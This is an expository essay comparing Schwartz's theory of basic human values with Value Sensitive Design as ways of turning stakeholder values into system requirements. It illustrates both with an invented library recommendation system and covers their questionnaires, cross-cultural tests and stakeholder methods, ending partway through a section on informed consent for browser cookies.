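# Schwartz's value theory and Value Sensitive Design as foundations for building stakeholder values into technical systems

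## What it means to encode stakeholder values

Schwartz's theory of basic human values is a social psychology theory about the broad goals that guide people's lives. Shalom Schwartz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set it out in 1992, with a questionnaire that measures how much each goal matters to a person. Value Sensitive Design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and colleagues began in the 1990s, is a method for designing technology in which designers try to account for human values throughout a project. Someone who wants software to respect what people care about can draw on either, but the two differ enough that the choice matters.

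A stakeholder is anyone a system affects. Stakeholders describe what matters to them in words like privacy, fairness and safety, and they do not all care about the same ones. A designer can give a computer only requirements (properties the system must have), labels (tags on the items it handles), weights (numbers that set how much each consideration counts) and rules of the form "if this, then that". Encoding a value means translating stakeholders' words into one of these forms. Researchers also call this "operationalising" a value, which means turning an abstract value into something that somebody can measure, check or compute.

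McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on making artificial intelligence act in line with human values. They argue that the hundreds of guidelines for AI too often describe values in vague language, so developers have to interpret the words themselves and may do so inconsistently. The reviewed papers also defined "value alignment" in widely varying and often shallow ways, and sometimes didn't define it at all. The review covers English-language computer science up to November 2023, and a single person sorted the passages into themes, so the themes partly reflect that person's judgement.

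### An invented example: the library

A hypothetical public library has a website that recommends books similar to those a reader has borrowed before. To do this, the library records the card number, title, checkout date and return date for each loan.

Value Sensitive Design (VSD) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who do not use it but feel its effects. In a library system that suggests books, the direct stakeholders are the readers who get the suggestions and the librarians who buy the books and choose the system's settings. Authors, who would like the system to suggest their books, are indirect stakeholders. So are parents whose children borrow books, unless the parents borrow too. Friedman, Kahn and Borning warn in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* that designers often forget the indirect group. For example, designers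 of computerised medical records often had insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind and gave too little thought to patients' privacy.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old borrows a book about depression. The teenager may want nobody to know, including a parent who may want to be told. The librarian wants teenagers to borrow such books without fear, but also wants to keep the log because the suggestions based on it bring people back. The book's author hopes the loan will lead the system to suggest the book to others. These wishes are all reasonable, but someone still has to decide how the log will work.

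Weights raise the same difficulty in numbers. Say the librarians want to help local authors, and the software scores each book like this:

score = match + *w* × local

Here "match" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a book resembles the reader's past loans, "local" is 1 for a local author and 0 for anyone else, and *w* is the weight. A bestseller has a match of 0.9 and a local novel has a match of 0.7. If *w* is 0.1, the local novel scores 0.8 and the bestseller ranks first. If *w* is 0.3, the local novel scores 1.0 and ranks first. The order changes when *w* passes 0.2. Librarians don't think of the value of local authors as a number, but someone has to choose one for *w*.

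### Values and their neighbours

Five words that people use loosely in conversation need separate meanings here.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the library |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Something a person considers important in life, across many situations | Privacy |
| Preference | A liking for one option over another, which may matter nowhere else | A reader would sooner browse covers than a list of titles |
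| Attitude | A favourable or unfavourable judgement of a particular thing | A parent disapproves of the borrowing log |
| Norm | A statement of how people should act in a given setting | Staff should not reveal a reader's loans without that reader's agreement |
| Requirement | A property of the system that somebody can check | The system erases the card number from a loan record within 30 days of the book's return |

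Schwartz and Friedman differ most in their vocabulary over how to separate values from preferences. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in life. By this definition, security and independence are values, while thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. Friedman and colleagues define a value more broadly, as whatever a person or group considers "important in life", and their examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea. They also count colour preferences in a screen layout as personal values, which they distinguish from moral values such as fairness, justice and human welfare. A designer who follows Schwartz would therefore treat the reader's liking for book covers as a preference, while one who follows Friedman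 could record it as a personal value but would then have to ask whether moral values should outweigh it.

Conversely, privacy is an obvious value for a VSD project on the library, but it is not one of the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory. A psychologist using that theory would look for the broader goal behind a reader's wish for privacy, which could be security for one reader and independence of thought for another.

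Confusing values with attitudes causes more practical trouble, because attitudes are much easier to collect. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) criticises survey researchers for inferring people's values from whether they agree with particular opinions. The same opinion can reflect different values. A person who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the top goal for society may be open-minded and tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears government control.

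Answers about particular matters also shift with circumstances. Schwartz cites a 1999 study by Clarke and colleagues of the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's four-item survey. The survey sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists", who put freedom and self-expression first. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each class changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and it seems unlikely that the respondents' deepest commitments had changed with the wording.

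The library's log is even weaker evidence, because it records only behaviour. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, while sacrificing some pleasure and independence. Similarly, a teenager who borrows a history of the Reformation may be devout, curious or writing a school essay. Schwartz prefers to measure the importance of values more directly. One could also look for a consistent pattern across many answers or loans from different parts of life, but he doubts this approach for surveys because it takes many more questions and the pattern may not be there.

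Designers turn stakeholder values into norms and requirements. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, treats a norm as what it means to respect a value in a given context, and a requirement as a more specific demand that guides the design. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* reports his example of a cage for hens, where the value is animal welfare. Chickens in their natural habitat like to walk around, so the norm is sufficient living space, and the requirement is 1,100 square centimetres per chicken.

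The last line is useful because an inspector can check it with a tape measure. But 1,100 square centimetres is a square about 33 centimetres on a side, which gives a hen little room to walk. A reasonable person could doubt that a cage meeting this requirement serves the value. The library's 30-day limit has the same weakness, since it is easy to test but does not protect a fifteen-year-old whose parent looks at the account on day three.

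A designer also cannot tell from the word "privacy" which requirement to write. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, points out that people who understand privacy as secrecy will want a system to collect as little data as possible, while people who understand it as control will want a screen where users decide who sees what. The library could satisfy one group and disappoint the other, even though both favour privacy. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, think VSD leaves design teams a lot of freedom at this point, and some teams would rather have a fixed procedure with a traceable path from each value to each feature of the system.

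### What people value and what is right

If the library surveyed the town and found that 70 per cent of parents want to see what their teenagers borrow, it would learn what parents want, but not whether it should show them the records. A larger or better survey would not settle that question either. Philosophers summarise this by saying that "is" does not imply "ought".

Both frameworks start from what people consider important. Schwartz measures it, and Friedman and colleagues use it in their basic definition of a value, although they accept the gap between facts and values. Van de Poel sees a difficulty with this definition, since some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, and that does not make discrimination morally valuable. He concludes that designers cannot simply adopt the values stakeholders state and should look for the values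 there are good reasons to pursue.

"Good reasons" may turn out to mean the designer's own opinions. Van de Poel denies that designers or their clients may simply decide, and proposes that the people involved scrutinise the values together through moral deliberation. The difficulty largely remains, since somebody still has to choose who deliberates and when they stop. But his objection to the plain descriptive reading still holds, because if a value is only what people say they care about, a designer has no ground for leaving a popular prejudice out of the requirements.

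### Two separate histories

Psychologists were measuring values before computers existed. In *Psychology and Value*, Steinert (2023) credits Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon with the first psychological theory of value, in 1931, and one of the first values questionnaires. They saw values as the key to personality and described six types of people, including the theoretical person, who seeks truth, and the political person, who seeks power.

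Schwartz's work builds most directly on a survey that the American psychologist Milton Rokeach published in 1973. Rokeach listed 36 values, of which 18 were end states, such as self-respect, and 18 were ways of behaving, such as politeness. Respondents ranked each set from most to least important. The list was not based on a theory. According to Schwartz, Rokeach gathered values from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits, then removed items to minimize overlap. Rokeach wrote that he could not yet claim the list was comprehensive or universally applicable. Schwartz later found that it left out important content, including tradition and power.

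Schwartz kept the idea that values are beliefs about desirable goals and that people differ in their value priorities, meaning how important each value is to them relative to their others. He added a theory that derives values from needs every person and society must meet, and a claim about which values conflict. He also replaced ranking with rating, so respondents can score two values as equally important. A designer could use a ranking as a rule for breaking ties, because it always places one value above another. Ratings leave some ties unbroken, which probably describes people more accurately but is less convenient for software.

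Friedman came to the study of values through computing. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace the method to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn analysed human agency and responsibility in the design of computer systems. The name first appeared in a short magazine article in 1996, and an edited book on human values and computer technology followed in 1997. One question in that book, according to its publisher, CSLI Publications, was how designers at a company that must earn revenue could work this way. In 1999 Friedman, Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning set up the Value Sensitive Design Lab at the University of Washington.

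VSD's earliest root dates from the same year as Schwartz's theory, but the two lines of work developed separately. Friedman had trained with Elliot Turiel, who studied how people develop moral judgement. When Friedman and colleagues propose that certain values are universal, they cite Turiel and Kahn, not Schwartz. Their purposes also differed, since Schwartz wanted to explain and compare people, while Friedman wanted to guide designers. Schwartz would count his theory a failure if the survey data did not fit it, whereas a VSD project fails if the finished technology harms the values it was meant to support.

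### Four positions

People who have thought about the step from values to systems take roughly four positions on how to go about it.

- Schwartz and the researchers who build on his theory hold that people everywhere recognise the same small set of basic values, with a predictable pattern of compatibility and conflict, so a designer can begin from a tested list and a questionnaire.
- Friedman and other practitioners of VSD hold that a designer should discover which values are at stake in a particular technology by conceptual, empirical and technical investigation, with direct and indirect stakeholders in view.
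- Van de Poel and others who concentrate on translation hold that a value cannot guide a design until somebody has worked it down through norms to specific requirements, leaving each step open to challenge.
- Critics from fieldwork and from ethics hold that a list drawn up in advance can hide what people in a given place care about, and that a record of what people value does not establish what is right.

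A designer could accept parts of all four, but they differ on several questions of fact. One is whether the same values hold across cultures. If they do not, a list that worked for a library in Leeds may mislead one in Osaka. Another is whether a person's scores predict what that person does. The library has thousands of book descriptions and no staff to label them by hand, so a designer also needs to know whether a program can tell which values a passage expresses, and whether human readers agree about it. The remaining questions are whether people who increase the weight on a value see the change they intended, and whether a similar method works on a language model that writes its own answers.

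The four camps disagree most about conflicts between stakeholders' values. A questionnaire may show that the parent and the fifteen-year-old weigh security and independence differently, and interviews may show why, but the library still has to decide whether the parent can open the log.

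## Schwartz's theory and the case for a universal set of values

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* holds that ten values are universal in the sense that people in all cultures recognise them, though people can rank them differently. If Schwartz is right, a designer can begin every project with the same list and only has to find out people's priorities.

In *Universals in the content and structure of values*, Schwartz (1992) asked what human values are about, whether a researcher could list them all, whether each one means the same thing to different groups, and how they relate to one another. He needed answers before he could compare countries, because scores for "freedom" are not comparable if the word means something different in each place.

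### Ten values from three needs

Schwartz defines every value as a guiding goal and distinguishes values such as security and benevolence by their motive, meaning the kind of goal a person is pursuing. To identify these kinds, he started from three requirements that every person and society has to meet: satisfying biological needs, coordinating with other people, and ensuring that groups run smoothly and survive. People turn these requirements into goals they can talk about, which Schwartz calls values.

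Conformity, for example, comes from the needs of interaction and group survival, because people who live together have to restrain impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes partly from an organism's need to master its surroundings and partly from the need for some independence when dealing with others. The table lists all ten values and the narrower values into which Schwartz and colleagues later divided them.

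| Basic value | Goal | Requirement behind it | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Organism, interaction | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Organism | Not divided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Organism | Not divided |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Interaction, group | Not divided |
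| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Interaction, group | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Organism, interaction, group | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of actions that would upset others or break social norms | Interaction, group | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Group | Not divided |
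| Benevolence | The welfare of people one sees often | Organism, interaction, group | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Organism, group | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The derivation is fairly loose. Someone else could start from the same three requirements and arrive at eight values or fourteen, and Schwartz accepts that he can't prove his list complete. To look for gaps, he invited local researchers to add values they thought his survey lacked, and in 19 samples they did so. Almost every addition grouped with one of the ten values. Chastity, for instance, grouped with tradition, and cleverness with achievement. A separate cluster, for good citizenship, appeared only among Polish teachers, and among Polish students the same items grouped with security.

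Schwartz also considered an eleventh value, spirituality, for goals such as inner harmony and finding meaning in life. It formed a recognisable cluster in only 42 per cent of samples, even after he relaxed the criterion, so he left it out. This makes the list more credible, because it shows that his test could rule a candidate out. But a designer working with a religious community may find that the list has no separate entry for something central to its members.

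### The value circle

Schwartz assumes that acting on one value often helps or hinders another. Someone who pursues personal success tends to neglect people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Someone who follows inherited customs has fewer new experiences, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity are compatible, because both lead people to behave in ways that those close to them approve of.

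Schwartz arranged the values in a circle based on many such comparisons. The order is self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, which sits next to self-direction. Tradition shares a segment with conformity but lies further from the centre. Each value has something in common with its neighbours. For example, power and achievement both involve being looked up to, and power and security both involve controlling threats.

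Schwartz gathers the values into four higher-order groups, which form two opposed pairs:

- Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition).
- Self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. In the library, a parent who wants to see the log to keep a child safe is acting on a conservation value, and a teenager who wants to choose books unobserved is acting on an openness value. These values are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so someone who knew the theory could have expected the two to conflict before interviewing either.

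The borders between values are drawn for convenience. Schwartz compares the circle of values to a colour wheel, where orange shades into yellow with no clear boundary. He wrote in 1992 that his own division was arbitrary and that a better one might replace it.

### From ten values to nineteen

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into nineteen values. They looked for separate ideas within the definitions of the ten values and checked the candidates against data from 344 earlier samples in 83 countries.

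An earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany shows why it is useful to measure concern for the stability of society separately from concern for one's own safety, instead of combining them in a single score for security. People who cared about the stability of society were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, but caring about their own safety made no difference to this opinion.

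The team also added two values that fall on borders between the higher-order groups. "Face", which lies between power and security, means keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation. "Humility", which lies between conservation and self-transcendence, means recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things. Face may best describe what the teenager with the book about depression wants to protect. With only the original ten values, a designer would have had to classify this wish under a broader value.

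Schwartz and colleagues tested the nineteen values on 6,059 people in ten countries, most of them university students. They dropped nine of the 57 questions for fitting poorly, and the answers to the rest separated all nineteen values. The nineteen values explained opinions somewhat better than the original ten. For example, they accounted for 16.5 per cent of the variation in whether people thought it hard to get ahead without lots of money, compared with 14.3 per cent for the ten.

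The finer scores are more useful when two parts of a value relate differently to another variable, such as age. In an Italian sample, older people cared more than younger people about nature (a correlation of 0.26 with age) and less about tolerance (−0.13), both of which are parts of universalism. In an earlier Italian sample with only a single universalism score, the correlation with age was 0.09, which would suggest that age hardly matters.

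A designer can work with nineteen, ten, four or two values, because the smaller sets merge neighbouring values on the same circle. A library that wants a rough picture of its town's values might need only the four higher-order groups, but if it is deciding who can see the log, it will probably want to separate personal from societal security.

### The questionnaires

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), asks people about their values directly. Respondents read 56 values, such as "social justice" or "an exciting life", each with a short explanation, and rate each one as a guiding principle in their own lives. The scale runs from 7 (supreme importance) to 0 (no importance), with −1 for anything opposed to their values. The values are divided into two lists, and before rating each list, respondents choose the values that matter most and least to them as reference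 points for rating the rest.

Adolescents and people with less education found these abstract ratings difficult. Schwartz therefore wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them. One item for personal security reads, "It is important to him to live in secure surroundings." The answers run from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". The word "values" never appears, so people can answer without having thought about their values. Most people think most values are good to have, so four of the six answers express some similarity to let respondents distinguish among the values they hold.

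The longer of two versions of the questionnaire was more reliable. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) compared versions by internal reliability, which approaches 1 when people answer the questions about one value consistently. The 21-question version in the European Social Survey averaged 0.57 for the ten values, and researchers can use it to tell apart only seven of them. The 57-question revision, the PVQ-RR, has three questions for each of the nineteen values and averaged 0.76. A library would have to decide whether its readers will put up with 57 questions, and many probably won't.

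### Why researchers centre the scores

Some people choose high numbers for nearly everything. To correct for this, researchers subtract a person's average over the whole questionnaire from that person's average on each value:

centred score = average on the value's items − average on all items

Suppose Ana and Ben both average 5.0 on the security items.

| Person | Security items | All items | Centred score for security |
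|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.0 | 4.2 | +0.8 |
| Ben | 5.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

Ana and Ben give security the same raw score, but it ranks above average among Ana's values and below average among Ben's. A program that used the raw scores would treat them the same, and would probably give Ben more security than he wants at the expense of something he cares about more. Schwartz and Cieciuch describe values as affecting behaviour through trade-offs, so the relative score is the one that matters when choosing between values.

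Centring also discards information, because Ben's centred scores can't show whether he really cares more than Ana about almost everything or just likes large numbers. The highest possible answer is 6, so with an average of 5.5 Ben can never score more than +0.5 on any value, while Ana could reach +1.8. On the PVQ-RR, where every value has the same number of questions, the nineteen centred scores always add up to zero, so nobody can score above their own average on all of them.

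Anyone who combines data from several studies should also check whether high scores mean that a value is important or unimportant. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* uses centred scores from a German version of the PVQ in which 1 meant "very much like me" and 6 meant "not like me at all", so a negative centred score means that the value is important. If a program merged these scores with data scored in the opposite direction without reversing one set, some people's most important values would appear to be their least important.

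### How the circle comes out of the answers

Nobody taking the questionnaire sees a circle or says which values conflict. Researchers recover the circle from the answers by multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that turns a table of similarities into a map. With nineteen values it works like this:

1. Researchers calculate each person's centred score for each value.
2. They correlate every pair of values across all the people. Nineteen values make 171 pairs. If people who score high on stimulation also tend to score high on hedonism, the correlation between these two is high.
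3. They treat correlation as closeness, so a high correlation calls for a short distance and a low or negative correlation calls for a long one.
4. A program places nineteen points on a flat surface and shifts them until the distances match the correlations as well as possible.
5. The researchers read off the order of the points around the centre and compare it with the order that Schwartz predicted.

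A made-up example with the four higher-order groups shows why a circle can appear. Suppose neighbouring groups correlate at −0.2 and opposite groups at −0.6. The correlations are all negative because centred scores add up to zero, so when one goes up others must come down. The program has to place every pair of neighbours closer together than any pair of opposites. No arrangement along a straight line does this, but a square does, because its diagonals are longer than its sides. The corners, in order, are openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, which is Schwartz's order.

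Some of the researchers' choices could favour the theory. In their 2012 study, Schwartz and colleagues started the program from the predicted circle, although they got very similar results from a different starting arrangement. In Schwartz's earlier studies, judges drew boundaries on maps of individual SVS items to see whether the items for each value lay together. A region counted as confirming a value if Schwartz had linked at least 70 per cent of its items to that value beforehand. This rule limits, but doesn't remove, the judges' freedom to draw boundaries that suit the theory.

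### The test in 20 countries

For the 1992 study, Schwartz averaged the results of 36 samples from 20 countries. Each of the ten values had its own region on the averaged map, and the regions lay in the predicted order. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging hides differences between countries and because Schwartz had revised the theory after the data put tradition outside conformity, which the earlier version had not predicted.

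Individual samples are a harder test of the theory. By 1993 Schwartz and his collaborators had 97 samples, covering 25,863 people in 44 countries. Most of the samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students. All ten values formed separate regions in only 29 per cent of the samples. The figure rises to 84 per cent if a value may share a region with its neighbour, as one would expect on a continuum.

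The two large oppositions held up much better. Openness to change opposed conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence in 94.

To check the order of the individual values, Schwartz counted how many swaps of neighbouring values it took to turn each sample's circle into the predicted one. Ten samples needed no swaps and the median was 1.7, while a random order would usually need seven or more. The match was somewhat better in Western countries than in East Asia and South America. Schwartz concluded that the predicted order is a reasonable approximation almost everywhere, though not universal. A designer can therefore rely more confidently on the opposed groups than on the position of any single value.

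Single words are even less dependable. In *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, Schwartz and Sagiv (1995) found that about 16 per cent of the items in an average sample fell outside the region where they belonged. "Healthy" was among the items whose meaning varied most. Schwartz and colleagues later suggested that health may be a value in its own right, with a meaning that differs between cultures. It is not one of the nineteen values, which leaves an awkward gap for anyone designing a hospital system.

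### The test in 49 cultural groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the nineteen values on a larger scale. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers gave the PVQ-RR to 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. A cultural group was usually a country, though Switzerland, Canada and Israel each supplied two groups and Russia three. The researchers used convenience samples recruited for their own projects, so the samples don't represent national populations, but their variety makes agreement between them harder to dismiss.

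On the map that combined all 49 groups, the nineteen values appeared in exactly the order the theory by then predicted. Schwartz and Cieciuch then rotated each group's map to line up with the combined one and calculated a coefficient of similarity for each of the map's two dimensions, counting 0.90 or more as a match. All 49 groups matched on the dimension from personal to social concerns, and 40 matched on the dimension from growth to self-protection. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell clearly short on the second dimension. Countries with higher scores on the Human Development Index, a measure of income, education and life expectancy, tended to match better on this dimension.

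The match was perfect partly because the prediction had changed. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues expected universalism to lie between self-direction and benevolence. All 15 of their samples showed universalism and benevolence in the reverse order, and the researchers had no definite explanation. The circle that Schwartz and Cieciuch tested already had benevolence next to self-direction, as in the 2012 data, and the combined map agreed with it. Studies with the SVS before 2000 had not shown the reversal, so the order of these two values may depend partly on the questionnaire, and designers shouldn't rely on it much.

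Some of the narrower values were hard to measure. Fifteen of the nineteen were acceptably reliable in at least 41 groups, but personal security was in only 16 and humility in only 4. People in many groups also did not clearly distinguish between achievement, dominance and wealth. The statistical model for these three fitted well in 22 groups. It fitted in the rest only after Schwartz and Cieciuch adjusted it to suit the data, which makes a good fit easier to get. They speculate that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less to people who are short of the means to live.

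*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a Chinese version on 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured all nineteen values consistently.

Average value priorities were rather similar across the 49 groups. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked near the top, and power and tradition at the bottom. The typical centred score was +0.79 for benevolence (caring about people close to oneself) and −1.40 for power (dominance over others). These are rankings within each group, and the data do not support comparing the level of a single value between countries. Schwartz (2012), in *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values*, reported the same pattern from 82 countries, along with large differences between individuals.

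Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, recommend comparing a group's priorities with the usual order across cultures. A library that surveys its readers and finds that they put benevolence first learns very little, because nearly everyone does. It would learn more from finding that they ranked tradition fifth, since tradition usually comes close to last.

### What a programmer gets from the theory

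With a short, fixed list of values, a program can store anyone's priorities as ten or nineteen numbers, each with the same meaning for every person. Interviews produce lists that differ in length and wording, so somebody has to reconcile them before a program can compare two people. A fixed list also works as a checklist. A team that goes through all nineteen values for the library's log may realise it has never asked about face.

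The definitions of Schwartz's values are short and public, so two people labeling the same book descriptions can start from the same wording, even if they end up disagreeing. Schwartz and Cieciuch also provide the PVQ-RR questionnaire in 47 languages, with scoring instructions. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of research on measuring personality, found that Schwartz's model of values was the most common, with 34 articles. A designer who uses it can therefore compare results with a good deal of earlier work.

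Unlike a plain list, the circle shows which values are likely to conflict. In a blog post, Schwartz (2022) wrote that people everywhere experience conflict between openness to change and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. Suppose the library lets readers adjust how much their recommendations favour novelty. A designer could foresee that a high setting will often bother readers who value tradition, and test for that before release.

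The theory doesn't justify calculating the conflict between two values from the angle between them. Schwartz and Cieciuch predict only the order of the values, not the distances between them, and the spacing on their combined map was uneven. Schwartz and colleagues also warn that the values directly opposite each other on the diagram are not necessarily the ones that conflict most.

Schwartz's map of values is based on correlations across people. Those who give high priority to stimulation tend to give low priority to security, but this does not mean that every decision forces a choice between the two. A library, for example, can offer adventurous books and keep its records safe.

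The largest gap is that Schwartz's theory organizes motives but doesn't explain which motives a system's features serve. The library's 30-day limit on loan records might protect a reader's independence, or the reader's public image, or neither, and a designer can't tell which from the circle. Even if the library had perfectly accurate scores for everyone in town, the staff would still have to find out how the rule affects people.

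## Value Sensitive Design and the case for finding values with stakeholders

VSD practitioners start with what Schwartz's scores leave open: whom a feature affects, and how. Only then do they put names to the values involved. Friedman and colleagues suggest going about it roughly like this:

1. Start from whatever is most central to the project: a value, a technology or a setting.
2. List the direct and indirect stakeholders.
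3. Write down how each group could benefit and how it could come to harm.
4. Name the value behind each benefit and harm.
5. Define the important values carefully, with help from the philosophical literature.
6. Look for conflicts between them.

The value at stake is sometimes obvious, as with an invasion of privacy, but a single effect can also involve several values. If a better view from the office improves a worker's mood, it may also improve the worker's health, creativity and output.

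If a parent looks at the teenager's library account, the obvious value at stake is privacy. If the teenager then stops borrowing books about depression, autonomy and health are at stake too. Writing down the harm also helps identify a remedy. The parent learns about the book from the account page, so the library needs a rule about who can open that page, regardless of how long it keeps the log.

Friedman's idea of a value has broadened over time. In 1997 she focused mainly on human welfare and justice. By 2006 she and her colleagues counted anything people "consider important in life", and Friedman and Hendry have since added an explicit emphasis on ethics and morality. Friedman never wanted to restrict the method to moral values, because ordinary matters can become moral ones. Wearing a bathrobe is a personal choice, but many people would consider it disrespectful at a dignitary's funeral.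 The wording of the library's overdue notices is a matter of convention, but it becomes a moral matter when a subject line names the book about depression.

### Whose values count

VSD practitioners sort stakeholders by role, because one person can have several. Friedman and Hendry give the example of a police officer whose patrol car carries a video camera. On duty she is a direct stakeholder, but if a colleague's car films her on an evening walk, she is an indirect one. Common indirect roles include the "bystander", who is near a user, such as a bus passenger who has to listen to a stranger's phone call, and the "human data point", whose details are held in a system they cannot access, such as a driver whose number plate a street camera records.

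Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder. Friedman and colleagues therefore prioritize people a system affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat. They also want advocates for people who can't represent themselves, such as young children.

One Value Sensitive Design project shows what a team can miss by consulting only users. Peter Kahn, Friedman and colleagues were studying whether a large screen with a live view of a plaza and fountain could do for office workers what a window does. The camera also filmed people crossing the plaza, who weren't users of the screen and didn't know they were on it. The researchers surveyed 750 of these people and interviewed 30 at length. More women than men were worried about their privacy, whether the screen was nearby or in Tokyo and whether one person or millions were watching.

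### Conceptual, empirical and technical work

A VSD project combines three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, the team works out who the stakeholders are and what the key values mean. For example, Friedman, Kahn and Daniel Howe defined trust as something between people, who trust others when those others could harm them and they believe they won't. An American expert board had instead called a computer system trustworthy if it was correct, secure and reliable. A team that adopts Friedman and her colleagues' definition will have to test the software, as the board's definition requires, and also ask what users believe about the company that runs it.

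In the empirical investigation, the team studies people using any suitable social science method. It might ask how stakeholders understand a value and which value they would give up first, or compare what they say with what they do.

In the technical investigation, the team studies or builds the technology itself. For example, some office video systems blur the picture, which favours workers' privacy, while others show clearly who is present and what they are doing, which helps colleagues who want to know who is around. The team can learn this by examining the systems, before interviewing anybody.

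Friedman and colleagues hold that a design makes some values easier to act on without deciding what people will do. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy to hold staff to account and hard for them to keep their appointments private, but staff may respond by entering vague appointments. A team therefore has to watch what happens after release and be ready to change the design. It may also conclude that it shouldn't build the system at all. Friedman and Hendry mention a team that might recommend replacing electronic voting machines with the old mechanical, paper-based system.

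### Thirteen values for designers

Friedman and colleagues list thirteen values that often matter in system design. The right-hand column of the table gives the nearest of Schwartz's basic values for each, though the matches are rough.

| Value | Working definition | Nearest basic value |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being | Benevolence, universalism, security |
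| Ownership and property | A right to possess, use, manage, profit from and bequeath an object or information | Power (resources) |
| Privacy | A right to determine what others learn about oneself | None |
| Freedom from bias | Absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups | None, though universalism is a likely motive |
| Universal usability | Everyone can use the technology successfully | None |
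| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will and feel betrayal | Benevolence (dependability), in part |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act towards one's own goals | Self-direction |
| Informed consent | Agreement by people who understand and can refuse | None |
| Accountability | Anyone can trace an action to the person or institution responsible | None |
| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration | Conformity (interpersonal) |
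| Identity | A person's sense of who they are over time | None |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind | None, though close to the spirituality that Schwartz left out |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs without harming future generations | Universalism (nature) |

The lists differ because Schwartz asked what people pursue in life, while Friedman and colleagues asked what people can reasonably expect of a system and of whoever runs it. Hardly anyone pursues accountability in the way that people pursue success or pleasure. Friedman and colleagues' list is easier to turn into requirements, since a tester can check whether a website asks for consent but would struggle to check it for benevolence. But stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition have no counterpart among their thirteen values, so designers who relied on this list for a library system might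 overlook reading for pleasure.

Friedman's list also lacks a structure like Schwartz's value circle. Friedman and colleagues name some typical conflicts, such as those between privacy and security and between accountability and privacy, but they draw these from experience and have no theory that predicts new ones. They acknowledge that some of the thirteen values overlap and that the list is incomplete. Friedman and Kahn's 2003 list had twelve values and did not include courtesy.

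Friedman and Hendry warn that designers may treat the values on any such list as the only ones that count, and so favour people whose values it already reflects. Each group of stakeholders could write its own list instead, but Friedman and Hendry keep theirs because starting from nothing takes a lot of time, and because a published list helps designers argue that values deserve a share of the project's resources. This seems right as long as teams use the list as a reminder after talking to stakeholders. A team that ticks off the thirteen values without talking to stakeholders is doing much the same as one that ticks off Schwartz's ten.

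### Informed consent and browser cookies

An early project on browser cookies shows how the three investigations can change one another. A cookie is a small file that a website stores through a visitor's browser, usually to recognise the visitor later. A third-party cookie comes from another company, often an advertiser. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59 per cent of websites that collected identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88 per cent of users wanted sites to ask.

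Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues began by working out what informed consent would mean online. They drew on the ethics of research on human subjects, including the Belmont Report, an American statement of principles from 1978. They arrived at five criteria, two for "informed" and three for "consent":

- **Disclosure:** the person receives accurate information about the likely benefits and harms.
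- **Comprehension:** the person interprets this information correctly.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the decision.
- **Competence:** the person has the mental, emotional and physical abilities needed to consent.
- **Agreement:** the person has a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw at any time.

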